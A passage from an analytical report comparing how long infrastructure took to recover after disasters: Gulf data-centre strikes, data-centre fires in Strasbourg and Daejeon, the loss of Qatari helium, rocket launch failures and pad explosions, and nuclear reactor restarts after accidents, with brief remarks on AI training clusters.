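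Other customers, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, often have to keep their data inside the country by law. Christian describes these customers as having to choose between a prolonged outage and breaking the rules. Their recovery time therefore depended on the building's. A few others had kept no remote copy.

The loss barely affected AWS as a whole, which took in a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 while both regions were impaired. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion that year, mostly on new infrastructure, according to Haranas. Saudi Arabia's communications ministry expected a new AWS region there to open in December 2026 (MCIT, *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December*, 2026). That region may therefore open before the damaged ones nearby recover.

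### Fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon

On 10 March 2021 a fire destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's four data-centre buildings in Strasbourg and part of a second. The other two did not burn, but the whole site lost power. OVHcloud began bringing surviving servers back in the second half of March, after smoke from a store of batteries interrupted the work on 19 March. It gave customers of the destroyed building replacement servers, many of them at its other sites. Some customers permanently lost data because their backups were also in Strasbourg.

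The fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon began on 26 September 2025, when a lithium-ion battery ignited as workers were moving it. The government shut down 647 systems as a precaution and later raised its count of affected systems to 709. The fire itself destroyed 96. Some of the most urgent services, such as post-office banking, returned within days, but only about a fifth of the systems were running again in early October. Officials set a target of 20 November for the systems staying in Daejeon and the end of December for those moving to another centre in Daegu, which implied a full recovery about three months after the fire.

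The Daejeon fire also destroyed about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, because their storage system had no backup elsewhere. As in Strasbourg and Bahrain, whether data survived depended on backup decisions made before the disaster. A second copy in another city would have cost far less than the buildings did.

The restart dates in these cases are poor evidence about the damaged rooms. In Strasbourg the first servers to return came from buildings that had not burned, and in Daejeon most of the affected systems were intact but switched off. The Gulf sites had a similar mixture of wrecked and intact equipment, but they were not safe for engineers to work in. By December 2026 they had already been impaired for three times as long as the Daejeon timetable allowed.

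### Helium from Qatar

The war also hit a supplier to chip factories. Ras Laffan, an industrial city on Qatar's coast, produced about a third of the world's helium until production halted in March 2026. Helium comes up from the ground mixed with natural gas. Plants at Ras Laffan collect it from what remains after they cool the gas into a liquid for export, so helium production stops when gas processing does.

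Fabs use helium mainly to control temperature. In plasma etching, a machine carves patterns into a wafer with an electrically charged gas, which heats the wafer. A thin layer of helium behind the wafer carries this heat away evenly. Helium suits this task because it conducts heat better than almost any other gas and does not react with silicon. Without it, some parts of the wafer would etch faster than others. Fabs also use helium to carry other chemicals into machines and to find leaks, since its atoms slip through very small gaps. Other gases can replace it in some of these tasks, but engineers must then requalify the process.

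Helium stocks give only short protection. Suppliers ship helium as a liquid at about −269 °C, and it slowly boils away even in insulated containers, which keep it for roughly six weeks. In longer shortages, buyers can bid for helium from other producers such as the United States, Algeria and Russia, and suppliers can give hospitals and chipmakers priority over uses such as party balloons. Fabs can also capture used helium and purify it.

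As a rough illustration, if the world produced 100 units of helium before the war and fabs used 25, losing a third of production would leave about 67. If fabs still got their 25, everyone else would have 42 instead of 75, a cut of 44 percent. If fabs recycled half of what they use, they would need to buy only 12.5 units, and the cut for everyone else would fall to 27 percent. These figures depend on the assumed share for fabs, but chipmakers can usually outbid most other buyers because helium is a small part of the cost of a chip.

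So fabs could in principle have kept going, but this doesn't prove that all of them did. The 2026 stoppages at Intel in Israel, Vanguard in Taiwan and TSMC in Arizona all had causes other than a helium shortage. That is only weak evidence that the shortage didn't reduce output, because a fab short of helium would probably cut back on its least profitable products before it closed. Total sales are also a poor test, because chip output could have risen during the year and still fallen short of its trend.

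An earlier interruption in Qatar ended much sooner. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies closed their borders with the country, and its two helium plants shut because they could not export their product. The plants were undamaged and restarted within about a month, once exporters had found another route.

In 2026 the strikes damaged the gas-processing units themselves, and estimates of the repair time run from three to five years. Few companies can make the huge heat exchangers and compressors in these units, and they build them to order. Counting from March 2026, the repairs would end between early 2029 and early 2031. Even on the shortest estimate, about three-quarters of the repair time remained in December 2026. The estimates cover only the damaged units. Undamaged units could restart much earlier and restore part of the helium supply, if staff can work safely and ships can get through.

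The Gulf's data centres and gas plants had very different customers, but the slowest step in recovery for both was replacing damaged equipment. AWS could rewrite its software in two days, and a helium buyer could sign a contract with an American supplier in perhaps a few weeks, but neither could speed up the replacement of a building's power system or a heat exchanger.

### A cloud region and an AI training cluster

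The Gulf strikes are the closest precedent for an attack on AI computing, but only a loose one. The services affected in both regions included Bedrock, which AWS customers use to access AI models. Training a leading model, by contrast, ties up at least tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, with fast connections between them and usually at a single site. It is harder to move than an online shop, which can rent a replacement server almost anywhere, because it needs a whole cluster of the right kind.

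The data is easier to protect than the hardware. During training, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which the run can resume. A company that keeps its checkpoints in another city would lose a few hours of training progress if its cluster burned down.

The company would then need another cluster to continue the run. Suppose the run had 40 days left and the company has a second cluster half the size of the one destroyed. If it can clear that cluster at once, and speed falls in proportion to size, the rest of the run takes 80 days, a delay of 40 days. The work already on the second cluster is delayed too. A company with no second cluster must rent one, and spare clusters are rare. Justin Copie, who heads a company that sells AWS services, told Haranas in September 2026 that people do not realise how scarce AI computing capacity is.

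New clusters take years to plan and build. In its announcement, the Saudi ministry also promised up to 50 megawatts of AI capacity from AWS and the Saudi company Humain, but only by 2028. A company that had already ordered chips for a new site could replace lost capacity sooner by sending them to a surviving building with spare power.

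## Rockets after launch failures and pad explosions

Rocket launches are hard to hide, whereas Amazon can choose what to announce about its damaged data centres. Public logs give the date of nearly every attempt to reach orbit since 1957, so anyone can count the days between a failure and the next flight. The return to flight is the first launch of a rocket type after a failure grounded it. Like a factory's restart, it is easy to date, but it does not show that the operator is flying as often as before.

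### Twenty groundings

The crewed cases below are accidents in orbital programs that killed the crew or forced them to abandon a launch. Each gap is the time from the accident to the program's next crewed flight. Dates are in Universal Time.

| Crewed flight | Accident | Next crewed flight | Months | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1 | 27 January 1967 | 11 October 1968 | 20.5 | Died |
| Soyuz 1 | 24 April 1967 | 26 October 1968 | 18.1 | Died |
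| Soyuz 11 | 29 June 1971 | 27 September 1973 | 27.0 | Died |
| Soyuz 18a | 5 April 1975 | 24 May 1975 | 1.6 | Survived |
| Soyuz T-10a | 26 September 1983 | 8 February 1984 | 4.4 | Survived |
| Challenger | 28 January 1986 | 29 September 1988 | 32.0 | Died |
| Columbia | 1 February 2003 | 26 July 2005 | 29.8 | Died |
| Soyuz MS-10 | 11 October 2018 | 3 December 2018 | 1.7 | Survived |

Tom Jones, a former shuttle astronaut, compared most of these accidents in the magazine *Aerospace America*. The delays he gives match the launch dates except for Soyuz T-10a, whose escape system pulled the crew clear of a burning rocket on the pad. Jones says the next Soyuz crew launched seven months later, but the gap was less than four and a half months.

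For the uncrewed cases, the gap ends at the next flight of the same version of the rocket. These cases include New Shepard, Blue Origin's small suborbital rocket, which sometimes carries passengers but had only experiments aboard when it failed.

| Rocket | Failure | Next flight | Months | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | 4 June 1996 | 30 October 1997 | 16.9 | Guidance software |
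| Ariane 5 ECA | 11 December 2002 | 12 February 2005 | 26.1 | Main engine nozzle |
| Antares | 28 October 2014 | 17 October 2016 | 23.7 | Main engine |
| Falcon 9 | 28 June 2015 | 22 December 2015 | 5.8 | Mounting of a helium tank |
| Falcon 9 | 1 September 2016 | 14 January 2017 | 4.4 | Helium tank, on the pad |
| Electron | 4 July 2020 | 31 August 2020 | 1.9 | Electrical connection |
| Electron | 15 May 2021 | 29 July 2021 | 2.5 | Upper-stage igniter |
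| New Shepard | 12 September 2022 | 19 December 2023 | 15.2 | Engine nozzle |
| Vega-C | 21 December 2022 | 5 December 2024 | 23.5 | Second-stage nozzle |
| Electron | 19 September 2023 | 15 December 2023 | 2.9 | Upper-stage power supply |
| Falcon 9 | 12 July 2024 | 27 July 2024 | 0.5 | Upper-stage oxygen leak |
| Falcon 9 | February 2026 | Within a week | Under 0.25 | Upper stage, after releasing its satellites |

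The median gap is 19.3 months for the crewed flights and 5.1 months for the uncrewed ones. Programs took between 18 and 32 months to fly people again after the five fatal accidents, but less than five months after the three in which the crew survived, which is quicker than the uncrewed median. The long gaps seem to be due more to deaths than to the presence of a crew.

Jones explains this partly by what engineers have to fix. If the escape system works, only the launcher needs fixing, and it is simpler than the spacecraft. Four of the five fatal accidents exposed weaknesses in the spacecraft: a flammable cabin, a parachute, an air valve and a wing. Apollo 13 doesn't meet the definition because its oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon, but it would fall between the two groups. Its crew survived, but the spacecraft needed changes, and the next crew flew 9.6 months later.

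The uncrewed median depends heavily on which cases are included. SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Rocket Lab's Electron account for seven of the twelve cases, with a median of 2.5 months, while the other five have a median of 23.5 months. No case in the table falls between 6 and 15 months, so adding a few cases to either group could change the overall median sharply. Adding two brief Falcon 9 groundings from later in 2024 would lower it to 3.7 months. Adding two rockets that damaged their pads, Sea Launch's Zenit in 2007 and SpaceX's Starship in 2023, would instead raise it to 6.4 months.

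New Glenn has no row in the table because it was still grounded on 5 December 2026, 6.3 months after the May explosion. It can still count towards the median, which is the seventh shortest of the thirteen cases, or 5.8 months. New Glenn has already been grounded for longer than that, so its return date won't change the median.

Rules of thumb match these dates poorly. The analyst whom GeekWire interviewed expected a rocket failure to cause a delay of three to six months, but only two of the twelve uncrewed gaps fall in that range. In Fortune's *SpaceX Could Be Grounded For Up To a Year* (2016), Tory Bruno, then chief executive of the launch company United Launch Alliance (ULA), put the usual time at nine to 12 months, and none of the twelve gaps falls in that range.

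Both tables leave out rockets that never flew again. Brazil's VLS-1 exploded on its pad in August 2003, killing 21 people, and Brazil eventually abandoned it without another launch. A median of successful returns excludes such cases. The twenty groundings are also a selection of well-known cases, so dramatic ones are probably overrepresented.

### From failure to flight

The 2018 Soyuz failure shows the usual steps in a compressed form. About two minutes after liftoff, one of the four side boosters failed to separate cleanly and struck the core of the rocket. The escape system threw the crew clear, and they landed safely. Jones describes what followed:

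1. Telemetry, the data a rocket radios to the ground, and video showed the collision but not its cause.
2. Searchers recovered wreckage in Kazakhstan. It helped investigators find that a sensor had failed to open a nozzle meant to push the booster away.
3. They traced the sensor's failure to a pin that workers had bent slightly during assembly.
4. Because the design was sound, the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, ordered inspections of later rockets instead of a redesign.
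5. Four Soyuz rockets flew without people before a crew launched on 3 December.

Roscosmos also had a deadline. The three people on the International Space Station had to return to Earth by early January 2019, before their docked Soyuz exceeded its permitted time in orbit, and managers did not want to leave the station empty.

Most long groundings come from redesign and testing. Orbital Sciences, which built Antares, replaced the rocket's old Soviet-made engines with a new type. Avio, which built Vega-C, redesigned a nozzle, but the new version failed in a ground test six months after the accident. Avio had to redesign it again, and Vega-C flew again about 17 months after the failed test.

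Finding the cause can also take up most of the recovery time. SpaceX took four months to explain why a Falcon 9 exploded on the pad in 2016 with its engines off. It traced the explosion to a helium tank inside the rocket's oxygen tank. The fix was mostly a change in how crews loaded the helium, so SpaceX flew again within two weeks of announcing the cause.

American commercial rockets also need Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses to launch. After New Glenn put a satellite into the wrong orbit on 19 April 2026, the FAA had to accept Blue Origin's investigation before the rocket could fly again (Fortune, 2026). The FAA approved the investigation within 33 days, according to SpaceNews' *Blue Origin completes investigation into New Glenn launch failure*. The rocket exploded on its pad six days after Blue Origin announced the approval, before flying again. The FAA can let flights resume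 during an investigation if it judges that the public is safe, as it did for Falcon 9 in July 2024.

Politicians can become involved after accidents with crews. Jones objected to a 2005 law that required a presidential commission after the loss of any crewed American spacecraft working for the government, even if the crew survived. He thought a commission could keep astronauts grounded for years. The shuttle record only partly supports that worry. The commission on Challenger reported after about four months, and the board on Columbia after about seven. NASA spent most of the remaining two years or so before the next flight on repairs, redesign and tests, though it did some of that work to meet the investigators' recommendations.

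### Why busy rockets return sooner

Falcon 9's groundings have shortened from almost six months in 2015 to under a week in 2026, while its launch rate has risen from about one a month to several a week. Frequent flights give engineers hundreds of normal launches to compare with the failed one, and spare engines and upper stages to examine. They also make a quick test cheaper. SpaceX can put its own Starlink satellites on the first flight after a failure, whereas a company with only outside customers has to persuade one of them to fly on it.

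After the July 2024 failure, SpaceX traced the oxygen leak to a cracked pipe leading to a pressure sensor. The company decided the rocket could fly without the sensor and removed the pipe. That kind of confidence comes from a long flight record. Jones makes the same point about Soyuz, whose family of rockets had flown more than 1,700 times by 2018.

Recovery times differ less between rockets when measured in missed launches instead of days. In 2024 a Falcon rocket launched about every 2.7 days, so 15 days on the ground meant five or six missed launches. A Vega-C flying twice a year would miss about four in 23.5 months. Falcon 9 was launching once a month in 2016 and missed four or five. The counts match only roughly, since the February 2026 grounding led to only about two missed flights, but a busy operator has a stronger reason to return to flight quickly.

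A rocket family with several versions can keep flying after one of them fails. The more powerful ECA version of Ariane 5 failed in December 2002 and did not fly again for 26 months, but the older version, which had a different main engine, flew again after four months. Soyuz rockets resumed uncrewed launches within two weeks of the 2018 accident.

Flight rate alone may not explain the difference. The Falcon 9 faults of 2024 and 2026 were small and affected only the upper stage, whereas Antares and Vega-C needed major new parts. Frequently flown rockets have also usually had their worst design faults corrected, so their remaining failures may be easier to fix.

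### Two pad explosions

A Falcon 9 exploded in 2016 while crews were preparing an engine test on the pad, and a New Glenn exploded in 2026 during such a test. SpaceX could postpone repairs to its wrecked pad because it had another in California, and it launched from there on 14 January 2017.

On 28 May, a fire broke out at the base of Blue Origin's New Glenn booster as its seven main engines ignited, and the rocket blew up. Nobody was hurt. The commander of the Cape Canaveral base called the explosion the largest seen there, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026).

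The blast destroyed Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket, a lightning tower and the transporter-erector, which carried the rocket to the pad and tilted it upright. It also bent beams in the main tower. The large propellant tanks survived, as did a hangar holding one booster and three upper stages. In Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year’s end* (2026), chief executive Dave Limp called the tanks' survival "good luck" because replacements take so long to arrive.

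Blue Origin could switch straight to lifting the rocket by crane, without a new transporter-erector, because it was already developing that method for a larger version of New Glenn.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 4 | Limp promises a flight by the end of the year |
| 30 June | 33 | Debris cleared, rebuilding under way |
| 5 August | 69 | Cause announced |
| 31 August | 95 | Modified engine parts due by this date |
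| 29 October | 154 | Tower reported rebuilt |
| 4 November | 160 | Target moves to January 2027 |
| 5 December | 191 | Still no flight |

Clearing the wreckage took nine days, Spaceflight Now reported. In July crews moved the launch table, a steel structure of about 900 tonnes that supports the rocket, into the hangar to inspect and adjust it, according to WFTV's *Blue Origin repairs key hardware after explosive test at Launch Complex 36*. On 1 June Limp said that workers could repair the tower in place, but four weeks later Blue Origin was assembling a crane to take it apart.

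Engineers traced the New Glenn explosion to the main oxygen valve of one BE-4 engine. Phelan (2026), in *We May Finally Know Why New Glenn Exploded on the Launch Pad*, reports that existing engines could be fitted with a slightly modified valve and that Blue Origin expected the new parts by the end of August. The fault also raised concern about ULA's Vulcan rocket, which uses the same engine and was already grounded by a separate booster problem.

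On 29 October, SatNews' *Blue Origin Reconstructs Launch Complex 36 Tower, Targets November Return to Flight* (2026) still gave November as the target, although Blue Origin's founder, Jeff Bezos, had said that month that he expected a December flight. On 4 November, Limp told staff in a memo that the flight would be in January. He blamed delays in rebuilding the pad, caused partly by bad summer weather, according to 凤凰网, which cited CNBC's account of the memo.

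A January flight would come between seven and eight months after the explosion. Most outsiders had expected a longer delay. Lapointe (2026), in *New Glenn Explosion Just Gave NASA a Headache*, wrote that the wait could exceed a year. Eric Berger of Ars Technica thought a 2026 launch was almost impossible and one in the first half of 2027 would be "heroic", according to techyes' *Blue origin explosion nasa leo setback delays* (2026). Berger was probably right about 2026. But if the January date holds, the outsiders will have overestimated the delay by much more than Limp underestimated it.

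The most pessimistic date, 2028, came from NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, and may not have been a forecast. In SpaceNews' *Blue Origin seeks to resume New Glenn launches by years end*, Isaacman said people had misinterpreted him. He meant that some of NASA's Moon missions on New Glenn were not due until 2028, which left ample time to repair the pad. The Jerusalem Post reported that he did say repairs would take "some serious time", but the 2028 remark is poor evidence of how severe NASA thought the damage was.

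NASA could not easily change rockets. Amazon could move satellites to other launchers, but Blue Origin had designed its Blue Moon lander around New Glenn's seven-metre-wide nose cone. The nose cone on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy is 5.2 metres wide, and its pads could not supply the lander's hydrogen fuel. NASA looked for alternatives anyway. By the end of June the lander's first flight had moved from late summer 2026 to early 2027, and its schedule depended on the repair of one pad.

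### Is the pad ever the slowest step?

A week after the 2016 Falcon 9 explosion, Bruno told Reuters that finding the fault and putting a trustworthy fix in place had always taken longer than repairing the pad. He predicted a grounding of nine to 12 months, about twice as long as the actual one, though he ran SpaceX's main American competitor and had some interest in predicting a long delay. His claim about pads can be checked separately from that forecast.

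| Setback | Damaged pad ready | Program's next flight | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares, 2014 | About 12 months | 23.7 months | New engines |
| Falcon 9, 2016 | 15 months | 4.4 months | Finding the cause |
| Starship, 2023 | Under 4 months | 7.0 months | Rocket changes and licence |
| Soyuz at Baikonur, 2025 | About 4 months | About 4 months | Pad |
| New Glenn, 2026 | Not confirmed after 6 months | None after 6 months | Pad, so far |

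The Antares failure supports Bruno's view. The rocket fell back beside its Virginia pad seconds after liftoff. Pad repairs took about a year, but the rocket's new engines were not ready to fly for another year. In the meantime, Orbital, which built Antares, sent two of its cargo ships to the space station on ULA's Atlas V.

*Blue Origin says New Glenn rocket will launch again* compares the New Glenn accident with Starship's first flight, which blasted a crater in the concrete under the pad. SpaceX was test-firing engines on the repaired pad by August 2023, but it did not receive its licence for a second flight until November. Repairing a crater is also a much smaller job than repairing a pad after a fully fuelled rocket has exploded on it.

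Falcon 9's pad took far longer to return than the rocket, but it hardly delayed SpaceX, which could launch elsewhere.

A crew took off safely from Baikonur, the Russian-run launch site in Kazakhstan, on 27 November 2025. The launch damaged only the pad, wrecking a platform that workers use to reach the underside of the rocket. Russia had no other pad equipped to send people and cargo to the space station. Cargo flights resumed from the repaired pad in March 2026. Having spare parts probably helped. Roscosmos had said soon after the accident that it had them.

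New Glenn is the clearest counterexample to Bruno's claim. Blue Origin expected the modified valves in August, and Limp blamed the November delay on the pad. The case is not quite settled, because engineers were still examining other possible faults in August. But Bruno's claim seems to hold mainly for programs that have a second pad or a rocket that needs a major redesign. Blue Origin appears to have recognized the value of a second pad. In August it began building one beside the damaged pad, using up to 2,500 tons of steel, according to *Blue Origin adding second pad to Cape Canaveral launch complex*.

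### After the first flight back

The space shuttle flew again 32 months after Challenger but never returned to its 1985 rate of nine flights a year. No later year had more than eight. The accident was one reason, and another was that the US government stopped using the shuttle to launch commercial satellites. After Columbia, the shuttle flew again after 30 months, but foam broke off the fuel tank again on that flight, and the next launch was almost a year later. Regular flights therefore resumed 41 months after the accident.

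SpaceX launched much more often after its 2016 pad explosion than before it. Falcon 9 flew eight times in 2016 before the September explosion and 18 times in 2017, partly because SpaceX still had its factory and customers. Blue Origin has also kept building rockets while its pad is out of use (Limp, 2026, *New Glenn Return to Flight*). Once the pad reopens, a stock of finished rockets would let it fly more often at first, up to the rate one pad can handle.

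Clearing a backlog takes longer than the grounding unless the operator at least doubles its flight rate. A rocket that normally flies twice a month falls ten flights behind during a five-month grounding. If it then flies 25 percent more often than planned, it gains one flight every two months and needs 20 months to catch up. In general, the time to catch up is the length of the grounding divided by the fractional increase in the flight rate, so an operator that cannot exceed its normal rate never catches up.

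Statistical studies of rockets mostly estimate how often they fail, which matters to insurers and satellite owners, and contain much less about how long they stay grounded afterward. A rocket's availability depends on both, so if two rockets are equally reliable, the one that flies more often has to recover faster to be available for the same share of the time. For example, a hypothetical rocket that flies monthly, fails once in 50 flights and needs five months to return is grounded about 9 percent of the time. If it flew 12 times a month with the same reliability, it would fail about every four months, and even a two-week return would leave it grounded about 10 percent of the time.

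## Reactors and one-of-a-kind research machines after accidents

Regulators cleared Blue Origin's rocket within weeks of its April launch failure, but after nuclear accidents regulators, courts and local governments have kept undamaged reactors shut for years. Reactor records give dates for both repairs and permits, which helps to separate delays caused by damage from delays caused by officials. A reactor restarts when its chain reaction begins again. Regular sales of electricity, which Japanese records call commercial operation, usually follow weeks later.

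### Browns Ferry, 1975

On 22 March 1975, workers at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, were using a candle to check for air leaks around electrical cables. The flame ignited the foam sealing the gaps, and the fire burned more than 1,600 cables. It shut down both working reactors and disabled several safety systems, including some that remove heat from a reactor after it stops, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission bulletin *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (1975).

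The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), had a repair plan 22 days after the fire but kept revising it during repairs. By late August the plan had reached revision 20, according to a letter from the regulator, the NRC (1975). When the NRC issued its safety evaluation on 23 February 1976, covering revisions up to number 37, it still wanted more documents (NRC, 1976). The reactors restarted around September 1976, about 18 months after the fire.

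TVA repaired the wiring while the NRC reviewed the work, so the 18 months can't be divided cleanly between repair and approval. Approval probably added at most the seven months after the evaluation, and TVA was still answering technical questions during that time. The plant later shut down for much longer without an accident. TVA stopped all three of the plant's reactors in 1985 because of safety and management problems, and they returned in 1991, 1995 and 2007.

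### The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The accident did not damage unit 1, which was about to restart after refuelling, but unit 1 did not restart until 3 October 1985, six and a half years later.

The NRC barred the restart in August 1979 until it could hold hearings on whether the owner could run the reactor safely. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island hearings take up restarting reactor* reported that the hearings would last four to six months. They opened on 15 October 1980, according to a timeline from Dickinson College, and the NRC did not vote for a restart until May 1985.

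New issues kept extending the process. The hearings reopened in October 1981 after operators cheated in their examinations, according to *Legal History of Three Mile Island* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In January 1982 a federal court blocked any restart until the NRC had studied the psychological stress it would cause local people. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling 15 months later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Decision to restart reactor at Three Mile Island is symbolic win* (1985) reported that voters in three nearby counties opposed the restart in 1982, and that Pennsylvania's governor and both its senators asked for a further delay in 1985. After the NRC's vote, appeals took another four months.

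Repairs and testing caused some of the delay. In 1981 staff found that sulphur had cracked tubes in unit 1's steam generators while the reactor was idle, and repairs continued into 1983. After the restart, the operator needed three months to test the reactor and bring it to full power, and the NRC had to agree at six points before power could be raised further.

The NRC also had other reactors of the same design shut in the spring of 1979, and they were running again within months. By this rough comparison, urgent equipment changes explain only a small part of unit 1's delay. Much of the rest came from doubts about its owner. These doubts had some basis, since the company pleaded guilty in 1984 to falsifying records of leaks at unit 2 before the accident. After its restart, unit 1 ran until September 2019, according to Physics Today.

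### Chernobyl's other reactors

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, destroyed unit 4 on 26 April 1986 and scattered radioactive material over the other three reactors. Crews cleaned units 1 and 2 with water jets, steam and polymer coatings, and wiped some rooms by hand with rags. They finished by early in the third quarter of 1986, according to Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant's *Power Units commissioning after the accident* (2011). Unit 1 restarted on 1 October, 158 days after the explosion, and unit 2 on 5 November.

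Chernobyl's Unit 3 stood next to the wrecked reactor and shared facilities with it. Western experts believed Unit 3 was too contaminated to save, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1 Chernobyl Unit to Go Back on Line*. Soldiers shovelled debris off its roof in shifts lasting minutes. Inside, workers tore out contaminated pipes and ventilation ducts and built a lead-clad concrete wall between the two units. Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant's *Post-accident operation and shutdown* dates the restart to 4 December 1987, 19 months after the explosion.

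Chernobyl never fully recovered, since it had lost one of its four reactors. Unit 1 at first ran in a "test regime", and the plant had 1,300 staff, compared with 6,500 before the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times article *2 New Reactors Will Be Completed at Chernobyl, Pravda Reports*. The Soviet government cancelled those two new reactors by the end of the following year, according to a CIA assessment. A fire closed unit 2 in 1991, unit 1 closed in 1996 and unit 3 closed in 2000.

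### Japan after Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Japan then had 54 reactors, most of them undamaged. Many kept running until their next scheduled inspection and then stayed shut. The last one running, Tomari 3, stopped on 5 May 2012, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026). Two reactors at Ohi ran from July 2012 to September 2013 under interim checks, but lasting restarts had to wait for a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), and its safety rules, which took effect in July 2013.

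An operator must apply to the NRA, do the work the rules require and pass inspections. It also needs local governments' consent, which JAIF describes as necessary though not legally binding. This process went differently at three reactors.

| Reactor | Months from accident to application | Application to NRA approval | Approval to commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | 28 | 14 | 12 |
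| Onagawa 2 | 34 | 74 | 58 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | 31 | 51 | 100 |

Sendai 1, in the far south-west, was the first reactor to restart under the new rules, in August 2015. The first 12 to restart were all pressurised-water reactors, unlike the boiling-water reactors at Fukushima. Boiling-water reactors have smaller containment buildings, and the NRA made their operators install filtered vents before restarting, but gave operators of pressurised-water reactors more time.

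Onagawa was the nearest nuclear plant to the earthquake's epicentre. The site stood just above the tsunami's peak. Water still reached the basement of unit 2's reactor building, but international inspectors in 2012 found the plant's structures remarkably intact. The local governor agreed to a restart in November 2020, nine months after the NRA's approval. The operator then needed almost four more years to finish safety work, including a sea wall 29 metres above sea level, and unit 2 restarted on 29 October 2024. Repair took up much less of the 13-and-a-half-year shutdown than new construction, which was needed only because the rules had changed.

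Safety construction can itself go wrong. In 2023 inspectors found badly filled concrete in the foundations of the sea wall at the Tokai 2 nuclear plant, and in October 2026 the operator postponed the end of safety work from December 2026 to February 2029, according to 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026).

Courts could also reverse a restart. In March 2016 a district court stopped Takahama 3 less than two weeks after it had returned to commercial operation. A higher court allowed it to run again a year later.

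### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast, is the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity and belongs to TEPCO, which also ran Fukushima Daiichi. The 2011 disaster did not damage it. An earthquake in 2007 damaged the site but not the reactors, and World Nuclear News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 resumes commercial operation* reports that the resulting outages lasted up to three years. JAIF's list suggests longer outages, with three of the seven reactors out of service continuously since July 2007.

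The NRA approved units 6 and 7 in December 2017. In 2021 it banned TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failings, and lifted the ban only in December 2023. Niigata, the host prefecture, consented in late 2025, after asking the national government for action on seven points. A year later, work had begun on about half of the 50 or so planned shelters, and none of the 88 planned improvements to evacuation routes was complete, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026).

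Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Unit 6 restarted on 21 January 2026, stopped within hours because of a control-rod alarm, and restarted on 9 February. A damaged electrical conductor stopped it again in March. It entered commercial operation on 16 April, about 50 days later than TEPCO had planned, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Start Commercial Operations of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor* (2026). Such faults are unsurprising after almost 14 idle years, and the delay they caused was short by comparison.

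Unit 7 was ready sooner but has fared worse. TEPCO loaded its fuel in April 2024, finished checking the main equipment that June, and then waited for Niigata's consent. A separate rule gave each reactor five years from approval of its construction plan to complete a backup control facility for use after a terrorist attack. Unit 7's deadline passed in October 2025 with the facility unfinished, and TEPCO began taking the fuel out again. NHK's *柏崎刈羽原発7号機 テロ対策施設 完成「延期」で調整 東京電力* (2026) reported that the company had aimed to complete the facility in August 2029, but in November 2026 it disclosed uneven concrete in part of the structure. The restart will now slip by more than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). Because the deadline expired during the wait for consent, unit 7 has been delayed by several years beyond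 the wait itself.

Regulators can shorten delays as well as cause them. In August 2026 the NRA changed the five-year deadline for anti-terrorism facilities so that it runs from the start of operation, which spared Onagawa 2 a shutdown that December (Ziegler 2026, *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*).

Fifteen Japanese reactors had restarted by August 2026. By JAIF's dates, they took a median of just under five years from application to commercial operation. Ten other reactors had applied but were still shut. Including them raises the median to 11 years, the time Onagawa 2 took, because each of the ten has already waited longer than that. Neither figure includes reactors whose owners never applied or chose to scrap them.

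### Months in the Soviet Union, years in Japan

| Reactor | Damage | Restart | Months after the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1 and 2 | Burned cables | About September 1976 | 18 |
| Three Mile Island 1 | None | October 1985 | 78 |
| Chernobyl 1 | Contamination | October 1986 | 5 |
| Chernobyl 3 | Heavy contamination | December 1987 | 19 |
| Sendai 1 | None | August 2015 | 53 |
| Onagawa 2 | Minor flooding | October 2024 | 164 |
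| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | None | January 2026 | 178 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 | None | Open case | More than 188 |

Recovery times were almost the reverse of what the damage would predict. Chernobyl 1, beside the worst reactor accident in history, restarted in a fifteenth of the time Three Mile Island 1 took. The Soviet state owned the reactors, judged their safety and decided who would clean them, and no court or local council could block its decisions. The state also wanted the electricity for the coming winter. Japan could replace its reactors' output with imported gas and coal, at a high price, so it could delay restarts without blackouts.

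The restart dates don't reflect the harm caused by the speed of the Soviet recovery, above all the radiation that clean-up crews absorbed. Public consent also came to matter once the Soviet system loosened, and in 1990 Ukraine's parliament halted construction of new reactors for several years.

In these cases the delay depended heavily on whether people trusted the operator. The NRA cleared Sendai's owner in 14 months, while TEPCO and the owner of Three Mile Island both had to show they were fit to run a plant at all. Officials might treat AI developers similarly after an AI disaster, by stopping undamaged data centres.

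### What the accidents did to the industry

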